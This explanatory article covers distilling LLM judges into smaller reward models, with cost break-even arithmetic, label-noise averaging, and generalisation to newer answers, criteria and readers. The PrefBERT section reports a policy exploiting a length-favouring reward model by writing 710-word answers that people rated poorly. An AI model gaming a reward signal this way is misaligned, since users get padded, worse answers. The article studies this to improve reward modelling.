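In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only pairs of answers to train such a student to score single answers. They made 22,000 pairs without human ratings. For 17,000 real user prompts, a model produced the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the prompt. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer had the wrong result.

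During training, the student is given the two answers separately. For each answer, it writes some reasoning and a score from 0 to 10. The reward is 1 if the better answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes successful reasoning more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so scores of 7.1 and 7.0 receive the same reward as scores of 9 and 2.

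The researchers compared this student with one trained on the same data to choose between two answers. On pairs with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter version that compared answers was right 59.2% of the time in one order, but right in both orders only 39.1% of the time. Its verdict changed with the order in 36.8% of cases. The version that scored single answers can't have this bias, because it sees one answer at a time. It was right on 53.8% of pairs and gave tied scores on 9.4%. If a tie counts as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the comparing student's 59.2% in one order.

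Averaging 32 scores for each answer raised the scoring student's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.7%, and a 70-billion-parameter version's from 65.0% to 74.8%. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties. Each score takes 300 to 400 tokens of reasoning, so 32 scores take roughly 10,000 to 13,000, while a scalar student generates no reasoning tokens.

Scalar students can also be competitive in accuracy, given enough data. On the full benchmark, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 60.9%, while the J1 student of the same size, which compares answers, scored 59.8%. The scalar model was trained on a million pairs, about 45 times as many as J1, but the two models also differ in their starting points and the kinds of pairs they used.

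A reward for the final verdict doesn't show which part of the reasoning was good. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, address this with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher gives feedback on text the student has written. They first trained three specialist teachers to compare answers about maths, code and safety, using 74,086 labelled pairs in total. The student then wrote a critique of a pair, and the matching teacher calculated its own probability of writing each token at that point.

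The training signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.6 and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the signal is +0.6. A critique of 3,000 tokens therefore provides 3,000 signals instead of a single right-or-wrong label. Each teacher is also given written criteria for its subject that the student is not, so training has to build these criteria into the student's weights.

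Su and colleagues tested the method with two 7-billion-parameter base models on 16 sets of pairs. In the table, mixed training means ordinary reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once. The specialists' figure uses the matching teacher for each set.

| Base model | Untrained | Mixed training | RM-OPD | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
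| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.1% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 75.1% |

One student can therefore roughly match three specialists, and with the second base model it did slightly better. Critiques of maths answers are long and made up 63% of all tokens. Without a correction for this imbalance, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. The written criteria added 1.7 points overall, but the average critique also grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, so part of the gain may have come from longer reasoning.

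The teachers in RM-OPD are the same size as the student, so this kind of distillation merges models without shrinking them. The student also compares two answers instead of scoring one alone, so a developer who wants a score for a single answer could replace the judge with RM-OPD but would still need anchors.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes hybrid designs that write a critique and then produce a number through a scalar head. These can do worse than plain scalar models. Zhou and colleagues trained their small student model this way on GPT-4o's labels, and it scored 64.2% on RewardBench, compared with 70.3% for the plain scalar version. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) instead compresses the written evaluation into a sequence of internal states, to keep the reasoning without generating the text.

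### What the replacement costs

In the invented service, scoring one answer against the pool takes 40 judge calls. Labelling 20,000 pairs in both orders takes 40,000 calls, but only has to be done once. After 1,000 answers (40,000 / 40), the student has saved as many judge calls as the labelling used, not counting the compute the student itself needs.

If T is the cost of training and s is the student's cost per answer, both measured in judge calls, the break-even point is:

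N = (40,000 + T) / (40 − s)

Training can take little compute; Zhou and colleagues' student took about three hours of high-end GPU time. If we ignore T, a scalar student that uses a tenth of a judge call's compute per answer raises the break-even point only from 1,000 to 1,003 answers. A generative student that averages 32 scores per answer, each using a tenth of a call's compute, raises it to 1,087.

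The size of the pool matters much more. The reward model must score 4,000 answers before it saves as much judging as its labels required if the pool has 5 anchors, and 20,000 if it has only one. The number of labels needed from the judge matters just as much, and a developer can sometimes reduce it by using programs to label pairs instead, as in *Codifying the Judge* (2026).

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a similar choice by training two policies. One was trained on scores from a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the other on scores from a generative judge with 8 billion. The probe needed 500 answers labelled by GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with the generative judge. The probe also produced the better policy, which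 scored 0.643 on a science test, against 0.594 for the other. The generative judge was slower partly because it writes text and partly because it is nearly five times the size of the probe's model. The speedup for the whole training run was smaller, because the policy still had to write its answers.

In the 40,000 calls, the judge compares new answers with one another. The editors' pool of 20 examples doesn't affect these comparisons unless the team puts the examples in the judge's prompt. The team could instead score answers against the pool and train the student on those scores by regression, but then 40,000 calls would produce only 1,000 training examples.

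The pairs may need new labels whenever the editors change their minds about what makes a good answer. A team that relabels all its pairs every month needs to score more than 1,000 answers a month to make up for the labelling.

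## When does the learned model judge new material better than its teacher?

A student trained only on a judge's labels can become more accurate than the judge. Whether it does depends mostly on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

### Why scattered mistakes cancel out

Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 75% of pairs and makes its mistakes at random. Nothing in the answers predicts the mistakes, so the student can't learn a rule that reproduces them on new pairs. It can only learn patterns that hold across many pairs.

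Suppose 20 of the training pairs each contain a clear explanation and a muddled one, and the judge labelled 15 correctly and 5 wrongly. The standard loss is lowest when the student gives the clear explanation a 75% chance of winning, which requires a score gap of 1.1. The student then scores the clear explanation higher in all 20 pairs, including the 5 the judge got wrong.

In effect, the student takes a majority vote among the labels of similar pairs. If each label has a 75% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time with 3 labels, 90% with 5, and 97% with 11. Real pairs don't fall into clear groups, so a student needs more labels than this to reach the same accuracy.

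A student that improves on its teacher also disagrees with it often. Suppose the student is right on 90% of new pairs, the teacher is right on 75%, and their mistakes are independent. Then both are right on 67.5% of pairs (0.90 × 0.75) and both are wrong on 2.5% (0.10 × 0.25), so they agree on only 70%. A developer who tests the student against more of the teacher's labels might mistake this for failed training, though even a perfect student would agree with this teacher on only 75% of pairs. Any student that agrees more often must be repeating some of the teacher's mistakes.

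### Why shared mistakes survive

As with repeated votes on a single pair, averaging can't remove a mistake that the judge makes on most pairs of one kind. If the judge usually prefers padded answers, the student will too, and more labels from the same judge will only reinforce that preference.

The table shows three imaginary judges, each right on 75% of pairs overall. The ideal student has enough labels to learn the judge's majority verdict on every kind of pair.

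| Where the judge is right | Judge's accuracy | Ideal student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On 75% of every kind of pair | 75% | 100% |
| Always on three-quarters of the pairs, never on the rest | 75% | 75% |
| On 90% of most pairs, but only 40% of the other three-tenths | 75% | 70% |

The third student is worse than its teacher because, on the kinds of pair where the judge is right 40% of the time, it learns the judge's more common answer and is always wrong. A developer therefore can't predict from a judge's average accuracy alone whether the student will improve on it. The developer also needs to know whether the judge is wrong more often than right on any recognisable kind of pair.

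### Simple programs as teachers

*Codifying the Judge* gives evidence of both effects. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs that score an answer by features such as word overlap with the question, readability, or the number of specific names and figures. They drew programs at random, combined their votes on which of two answers was better, and averaged the accuracy over five preference datasets. The last column shows the accuracy a simple majority vote would achieve if the programs were equally accurate and their errors were independent.

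| Programs voting | Measured accuracy | Accuracy with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| 20 | 71.1% | 86% |
| 50 | 71.4% | 96% |

Going from one program to three helps as much as it would if their mistakes were independent. Beyond 20 programs, accuracy barely rises, probably because most of the remaining mistakes are shared by many programs.

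The researchers also used the best programs to relabel 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, whose original labels came from GPT-4. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels and tested each model on new pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

| Training pairs | Labels from | Labelling cost | Agreement with GPT-4 on new pairs | RewardBench accuracy |
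|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.23% | 52.23% |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.20% | 55.83% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.24% | 57.52% |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.79% | 61.57% |

Both students trained on the programs' labels did better than the programs, which agreed with GPT-4 on 88.78% of the Prometheus pairs and 81.13% of the JudgeLM pairs. The main reason may be the ability the students kept from their base model, and not averaging. That base model, prompted as a judge with no extra training, scored 94.12% and 83.68% on the same datasets.

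On RewardBench, students trained on the programs' labels beat those trained on GPT-4's by 3.60 and 4.05 points, and the programs' labels cost about a fiftieth as much. The student trained on GPT-4's Prometheus labels probably learned patterns specific to that dataset, which didn't help elsewhere. Inconsistent labels are a less likely explanation. GPT-4 may respond to subtleties that a small student can't detect and that act as noise in its training, whereas a program applies the same rule to every pair. But this student agreed with GPT-4 on 97% of new pairs, so it had little trouble learning the labels.

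All four students also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues' student, which was the same size, scored 70.3% on RewardBench with ordinary hard labels from GPT-4o. Nearly half of the JudgeLM gain came from one set of maths pairs, where accuracy rose from 83.0% to 97.5%. The results show that crude labels can be good value, but not that they can produce a good reward model.

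Consistent labels can also be systematically wrong. RewardBench includes adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't do what the user asked. On two sets of these pairs, the student trained on the programs' Prometheus labels was right only 14.9% and 16.3% of the time, compared with 39.6% and 22.8% for the student trained on GPT-4's labels. Random mistakes would leave a student near 50%, so a score of about 15% means that it has learned a rule that usually picks the wrong answer on these pairs.

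### Learning from readers' votes

Creative writing has no correct answers to check against, so a reward model has to learn what readers like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they enjoy.

Upvotes are a noisy measure of quality. Some of the noise is random and averages out, but some is biased. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, and the longer story had more upvotes in 65% of the pairs. The researchers therefore paired two stories only if both had at least 10 upvotes, the vote counts differed by at least 25%, and the more popular story was also the newer one. They then removed pairs until the longer story was the more popular one in half of them. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

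| Model | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained to score one story at a time | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, trained to choose between two stories | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Generative model trained to write out its reasoning first | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

Training raised a small Llama model's accuracy by about 20 points, making it more accurate than much larger judges. Its teachers were Reddit readers, so the result shows that a trained model can beat a prompted judge, but not that it can be more accurate than its own labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old, and a current judge might close the five-point gap.

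The trained model judged worse when asked to write out its reasoning. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of taste. Another possible cause is that the model learned its reasoning from explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70% of the time.

Correcting biases in the data mattered more than adding pairs. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.03 million pairs, more than 20 times as many as in the corrected data, but didn't balance story length. Its accuracy levelled off at 70%, and it strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. Without the rule that the winner must be newer, accuracy levelled off at 65%.

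### How much of this is one community's taste?

The training and test stories came from the same forum, so a model scores higher if it has learned what that forum's readers like. The prompted judges got some help with this, since several of the prompts the researchers tried asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. The researchers kept the best prompt for each family of models. But unlike the learned model, the judges weren't trained on tens of thousands of past votes.

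Some of the readers' tastes are easy to identify. Fein and colleagues trained a simple model on 32 features extracted automatically from the pairs, and it predicted 61% of the votes on held-out pairs. Readers tended to favour introspection, dark humour and stories that refer to themselves as stories, and to dislike long passages of world-building and narrators who never look beyond their own perspective.

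The researchers also tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people from a group of 46 crowdworkers in the US and UK compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories. They chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time, which is better than chance but a small advantage given that the two stories were ranked first and last out of 64. The stories may have been too similar for people to have strong preferences. The crowdworkers didn't evaluate a prompted judge's rankings, so the study doesn't show which method works better on new stories.

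The reward model did worse still on other writing benchmarks. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% across five sets of pairs, mostly edited, machine-written drafts, and was 52% overall (2,463 of 4,736 pairs). Both the raters and the kind of writing had changed, and reward models are often less accurate on text from unfamiliar generators, so differences in taste may explain only part of the drop.

Much of the 20-point gain therefore seems to come from knowledge of this forum's stories and readers. That knowledge is useful for recommending stories on the forum, but a developer who wants a general judge of fiction has little reason to choose this reward model over a strong prompted judge.

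### A small scorer that keeps a reference answer

A developer can also combine the two methods by training a small model to compare each new answer with a reference answer. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* with PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters. It reads the reference answer and the new answer, but not the question, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

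The researchers trained the model by regression on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. They describe these as human ratings, but part of the data comes from Prometheus, where GPT-4 produced the labels.

They then used PrefBERT to train a policy with 3 billion parameters to answer open-ended questions. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a reward model that is about 20 times PrefBERT's size and doesn't use a reference. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers used the same scale to rate answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer.

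| Policy | Average length | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 194 words | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 258 words | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Trained with the larger reward model | 710 words | 3.99 | 2.55 |

GPT-4 rated the two trained policies almost equally, but people much preferred the one trained with PrefBERT. The other policy was trained with the larger reward model, whose scores rose with length, and it soon reached its output limit. A reference of ordinary length may have kept PrefBERT from rewarding length. The two scorers also differ in their base models and training data, so the reference may not be the only cause. The table's human rating for PrefBERT is probably too low, because it combines three question sets with averages of 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6.

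Li and colleagues tested the policy that PrefBERT helped to train, so their results don't show whether PrefBERT is more accurate than the raters it learned from. They do show that a very small scorer can be useful if it has a reference answer to compare each answer with. An editor can read and replace a reference answer, as she can with an example in a pool. But every question needs its own reference, which is manageable for a fixed set of training prompts. The hypothetical question-answering service can't write one in advance for every question its users might ask.

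### How small can the student be?

Very small models are poor judges when developers only prompt them. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on RewardBench. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right on 44.5% of the hard chat pairs and 47.8% of the safety pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Reasoning first raised its accuracy on ordinary chat from 64.0% to 83.0%, but only to 46.6% on hard chat and 48.1% on safety. With reasoning, the model with 4 billion parameters scored 78.8% on hard chat and 87.7% on safety.

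*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports that the performance of prompted judges on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard drops by 41% when the judges have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suspect that small models are better at generating text than at judging it, so they have the model read an answer and guess the instruction behind it. The score is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction.

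Training on ratings can make much smaller models useful, especially if each has a narrow task. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained models with 400 million parameters that read two answers together and fill in a blank with the number of the better one. Three specialists, for chat, reasoning and safety, averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, compared with 91.0% for a reward model with 70 billion parameters. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three subjects scored 75.6%, while three specialists with 150 million parameters each scored 78.4%.

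The small specialists matched the largest model on reasoning (91.2% against 90.6%) but fell well behind on chat (78.8% against 89.7%). Pan notes that the scores aren't directly comparable, because the small models saw both answers at once, while reward models on the benchmark normally score each answer alone. A developer who uses specialists also has to sort questions by subject before scoring the answers. Pan tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights, but the merged model didn't do well across all subjects.

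Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead trained small general-purpose models on 26 million pairs they selected from a collection of 40 million. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.6 billion | 70.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 1.7 billion | 75.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 4 billion | 77.8% |
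| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 79.3% |
| Best earlier open reward model tested | 70 billion | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Undisclosed | 70.4% |

The smallest of these models is from the same Qwen3 family and is the same size as the prompted judge that did worse than guessing on hard chat and safety. After training, it scored 85.2% on RewardBench overall, although the two tests used different procedures. A collection of 40 million public pairs may also overlap with the benchmarks, which would inflate the scores.

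Larger reward models still do better when the training data stays the same. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added 8.4 points, and *RewardBench* (2024) found a similar trend in two older model families trained on fixed datasets. There is no single minimum size for a reward model, but a small one needs either a narrow task or a lot of good data. The invented team has 20,000 pairs, less than a thousandth of what Liu and colleagues used, so it should probably start with a base model of several billion parameters.

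### Finding the mistakes that don't cancel

Liu and colleagues also selected their data in a way that addresses shared mistakes. They began with pairs that people had checked under strict rules, using search engines to verify factual claims and running code where necessary. They kept these human labels for testing and trained a reward model on labels from language models.

Whenever the reward model got a human-labelled pair wrong, the researchers searched the unchecked data for up to eight similar pairs. When it got a pair right with 90% confidence, they looked for only one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts, and the researchers combined the labels so that no single model's bias would dominate. They repeated this eight times and collected about a million pairs. They then used the resulting reward model and another trained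 only on human-checked labels to select from the remaining millions of pairs.

This puts more labelling effort into the kinds of pair the reward model gets wrong. Adding pairs at random would mostly improve the reward model on kinds it already handles well. The human labels are essential, because a developer who tests the reward model only against the judge's labels will count any mistake it shares with the judge as a correct answer.

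### When to expect a better student

The clearest successes came on stable tasks. Tastes on the forum changed slowly enough for votes from before 2023 to predict later ones. In the invented service, the rules on tenancy deposits might change, though the reason bread rises won't. If they did, a student trained on last year's labels would keep rewarding answers that give the old rules, while the team could correct a prompted judge by adding one sentence to its instructions.

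A student also needs enough labels from material like the answers it will score. The story model had 43,827 pairs from the forum where the researchers tested it, but it was barely better than guessing on most other writing. The invented team should draw its pairs from questions users really ask, not just from the subjects in the editors' pool.

Finally, the labels' mistakes must not all favor the same kind of answer. The team can check by having its editors label about 100 pairs of each kind it is concerned about, such as a short, accurate answer against a padded one. If the judge agrees with the editors on only 40 of the 100, it is probably wrong more often than right on that kind of pair (the margin of error is about 10 points). More labels from the same judge would then make the student worse, so the team should correct the judge's labels for these pairs before training.

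## Where does the learned model stop generalising?

A reward model can encounter new questions, answers from newer models, new criteria, and users with different preferences. In the invented service, someone may ask about heat pumps, which none of the training pairs cover. The team may switch to a newer language model whose mistakes are harder to spot. The editors may decide that every answer must name a source. The readers may include both ten-year-olds and plumbers, who are likely to prefer different answers.

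With new questions or newer answers, the reward model has to apply the same standard to unfamiliar text, and labels for that text usually help. But a new criterion or a different reader can change which answer is better, even in a pair the model saw in training. More labels can't fix this unless the model's input also includes the criterion or the reader's preference.

### Answers from newer models

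In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately trained judges evaluate newer models' answers. They used questions with checkable answers, so the labels didn't depend on personal taste. Their main source was DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. They sorted nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer, although all nine came out between June 2024 and March 2025.

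The researchers drew 20 answers to each question from each model and paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model, so a judge couldn't use one model's style as a clue. The weak and strong sets covered the same questions. They then trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) to compare two answers, explain their reasoning and give a verdict. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for training, and the researchers used them in three ways:

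- In supervised fine-tuning, the judge imitates explanations that reached the right verdict.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training makes those explanations more likely and explanations that reached the wrong verdict less likely.
- The third recipe combines the two.

A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly in both orders, so tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25%. Judges trained on weak models' answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones. Retraining on strong answers raised scores on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the three base models.

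| Training recipe | Moving from weak to strong answers | Effect of retraining on strong answers | Effect of retraining on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −3.0 | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| DPO | −3.4 | +5.2 | −0.4 |
| Both | −4.3 | +5.8 | −0.6 |

Base models with no judge training lost about as much as the trained judges, probably because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. The loss alone therefore doesn't show that training failed to generalise. The gain from retraining on strong answers is better evidence that it did. If strong answers were simply better training material, retraining on them would have helped with weak answers too, but the retrained judges did slightly worse on those on average.

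Most of what the judges learned from weak answers still carried over to strong ones. With the combined recipe, training on weak answers raised Mistral's accuracy on strong answers from 38.0% to 65.2%, and retraining on strong answers raised it to 71.1%. Skipping the retraining would therefore lose 5.9 percentage points of accuracy.

Retraining also does little harm to a judge's performance on older answers. Across the nine combinations of base model and recipe, the change in performance on weak answers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A developer can therefore usually replace an old judge with a retrained one, even if some of the answers still come from older models.

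Continuing to train the old judges worked less well than starting again. Singh and colleagues took DPO judges trained on weak answers and trained them for one more pass on strong answers. On strong answers, one judge improved by 3.3 points, one by 0.7 and one not at all, and all three stayed 3.7 to 4.3 points behind judges trained on strong answers from the start. Singh and colleagues write that the advantage of full retraining largely disappears, but the values they plot to support this match the updated judges' gains over the old ones, not their distance from the retrained ones. The update used one pass instead of the three in full training, so a longer update might close the gap.

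The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects including law, business and science. Judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers and gained 1.3 to 4.4 from retraining. How soon a judge needs new labels therefore depends on the subject. It presumably also depends on how much the answers have changed, and these experiments cover less than a year of new models. Answers also change when a developer trains a policy on the reward model's scores, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* warns that this can leave those scores miscalibrated.

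### New questions

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of new questions by comparing the judge's accuracy on two sets of new answers, one to questions from the training data and one to questions outside it. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. In the remaining comparison, it was 0.6 points higher.

This drop probably occurred because the judges had memorised some of the correct results. A judge that has memorised a problem's answer doesn't need to follow the reasoning. The largest model had the largest drops, which fits this explanation, since larger models tend to memorise more. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because the untrained base models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points.

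The accuracy on unseen questions is the realistic figure for a developer, because most users ask something new. The higher figure applies only when the same questions are repeated, as when a policy is trained on a fixed set of prompts. Accuracy dropped less on MMLU-Pro, by 1.2 to 4.5 points. It may drop even less on questions such as "Why does bread rise?", which have no single result to memorise, but nobody has tested this.

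### Do scalar reward models have the same problem?

Singh and colleagues' judges compare two answers and write out their reasoning, so the exact losses and gains don't apply to scalar reward models. Scalar reward models probably still need fresh labels, because any model trained on old answers learns to recognise the mistakes that old models make.

The closest evidence on scalar models comes from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which varies the dataset instead of the model that wrote the answers. They trained small reward models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on real preference labels and used them to label new pairs for students with 8 billion parameters. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one dataset and testing on the others in the same category.

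An ordinary student's advantage over its teacher often shrank on a new dataset. One student beat its teacher by 1.5 points on the harmlessness dataset both had learned from, but by only 0.5 on another. The improvement a student gains by averaging out its teacher's scattered mistakes may therefore be partly specific to one dataset.

Le and colleagues suspected that training overwrites general knowledge in the base model, so they added a penalty that keeps the student's internal representation of an answer close to the base model's. In one test, this raised the student's advantage on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Even with the penalty, one student did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on a new dataset. The datasets differ in their questions, answers and raters, so we can't tell from these results which difference hurt performance.

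Scalar models may generalise less well than judges that write out their reasoning. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares scalar value models, which estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out, with value models that reason in writing. The reasoning models were somewhat more accurate on familiar problems, and their lead grew as the problems became less familiar, until their error was less than half that of the scalar models on a set of competition maths problems. This is only weak evidence about reward models, which do a different job from value models.

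### New criteria

The best-known warning about new criteria comes from tests of judges built in 2023. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2025, first published in 2024), Huang, Bu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with four judges that other teams had fine-tuned from open models. They used each judge's own test set and adversarial pairs, in which the wrong answer is more fluent or more detailed than the right one. The last column gives the range over four sets of these pairs.

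| Judge | Own test set | GPT-4 on the same set | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 84.2% | 23–47% |
| PandaLM | 69.0% | 75.8% | 17–43% |
| Auto-J | 53.6% | 56.9% | 21–47% |
| Prometheus | 0.86 (correlation) | 0.74 (correlation) | 17–33% |

The judges came close to GPT-4 or beat it on their own test sets. On every set of adversarial pairs, they scored below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. They had evidently learned to reward polish, which usually goes with quality, but in these pairs the worse answer was the more polished one.

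They also did badly at tasks in an unfamiliar format. Prometheus was trained to grade single answers. When Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test set, it was right 25% of the time. When they had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades, it was right 54% of the time.

The researchers then gave Auto-J and Prometheus new criteria, such as whether an answer is factually correct or whether a message is toxic. In eight tests of single answers, the judges did slightly worse with instructions written for the criterion than with their original, general ones. If the judges had been using the instructions, the new ones should have helped. In one clear exception, instructions about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 72% to 87% when it compared pairs of answers for safety.

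Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. A general language model works out what to do from its instructions. After training on thousands of examples with one prompt format and one kind of verdict, the model can produce the right output without using the instructions, and it gradually stops responding to them. When asked to explain their reasoning before the verdict, two of the judges couldn't, and kept to the output format they had learned.

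To support this conclusion, the researchers trained three very different student models on the same data. One wrote its verdict as text, one had a new output layer in place of the original, and one was a classifier about a twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's data, the students scored 83 to 85 out of 100 for agreement with one another and 64 to 65 for agreement with GPT-4. On Prometheus's data, their scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with one another and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

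The students' agreement with one another shows that the data mattered much more than the architecture, but it is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. Students that average out a teacher's random mistakes would also agree with one another more than with the teacher, and they would be more accurate than the teacher as a result. The results on adversarial pairs and new criteria are stronger evidence of overfitting, because averaging can't explain them.

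A scalar reward model is a classifier of this kind by design, and it can't take on a new criterion without new labels.

### What more varied training changed

Later teams have tried to prevent this by training on many criteria at once. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, trained a model on 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria. Like a scalar reward model, it doesn't generate text, but its input includes the criterion. It outputs a probability for each level of a written scale, for example from "names no source" to "names a source for every claim".

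RubriX chose the correct level 75.4% of the time on criteria that were not in its training data, compared with 49.8% for its base model prompted as a judge and 57.1% for Jev, a commercial judge. A trained model can therefore learn to use a criterion in its input instead of memorising a single standard. The judges from 2023 mostly failed to do this.

But the unseen criteria came from the same sources as the training data, and about three-quarters of the test judgements came from one of them. On eight sets of answers that people had labelled, RubriX was never the most accurate of the three models; Jev led on six and the prompted base model on two. RubriX was within about five points of the leader on most sets, but trailed Jev by 11.6 points on news summaries and 14.1 on lawyers' checklists. The developers ran these tests on their own model, so the weak results are probably more reliable than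 the strong ones.

More varied training has made judges better at new criteria that resemble those they were trained on. They are still better at some criteria than others, so a developer has to check each new kind of criterion.

### Users who want different things

Suppose a question has a short answer A, which 70% of readers prefer, and a long answer B, which 30% prefer. A reward model whose only input is the question and an answer gives each answer the same score for every reader. After training on these readers' choices, it ranks A above B for everyone, which is wrong for 30% of them. A bigger model or more labels wouldn't help, because A's score can't be both higher and lower than B's. If readers were evenly split, the two scores would be equal and couldn't help anyone choose between the answers.

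*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a single score as especially crude for trade-offs of this sort, such as the one between conciseness and completeness. The score is crude because the model has no input for what the reader wants. If p is a statement of what the reader wants, the model can compute r(x, p, y) instead of r(x, y), which is still a single score. It can then score A higher when p is "keep it brief" and B higher when p is "explain every step".

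In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether existing reward models use such a statement when given one. They took 1,097 requests for chat, creative writing, reasoning, and safe answers to questions that sound dangerous. For each request, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four versions of the request, each making a different answer the best choice.

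In one example, the original request is about armed robbery. One version comes from someone who needs a precise definition for legal documents, and the best answer is formal and very short. Another comes from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers, and the best answer is long and chatty. Each version also has two paraphrases, to check whether a model's ranking depends on the wording.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and prompted judges. The table shows how often four of them scored the intended answer highest among four possible answers, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column shows how often each one ranked the answers in the same order for all three wordings.

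| Model | Intended answer ranked first | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to score each | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, scalar | 25.2% | 0.6% |

Even the best model, at 49.27%, missed the intended answer about half the time. Every model had the preference in its input, so the impossibility described above doesn't explain the failures. A likelier reason is that most preference data contains pairs in which one answer is better for almost everyone. A model can fit such data without learning how a request for plain language should change the ranking.

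Training helps, but size alone doesn't help much. Liu and colleagues' scalar Skywork model, which has 8 billion parameters, performed almost as well as a prompted judge with 235 billion and was far less sensitive to wording. The prompted judge did much worse when it scored answers one at a time from 1 to 10, perhaps partly because the test counts a tie for first place as a failure and judges often give several answers the same mark.

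Language models wrote the benchmark's answers and tailored requests, and people checked only a fifth of the instances, so it is unclear how often a careful reader would agree with the intended choice. The best scalar model did worst on reasoning (42.0%, compared with 56.1% on chat), perhaps because two correct proofs can differ only slightly in style.

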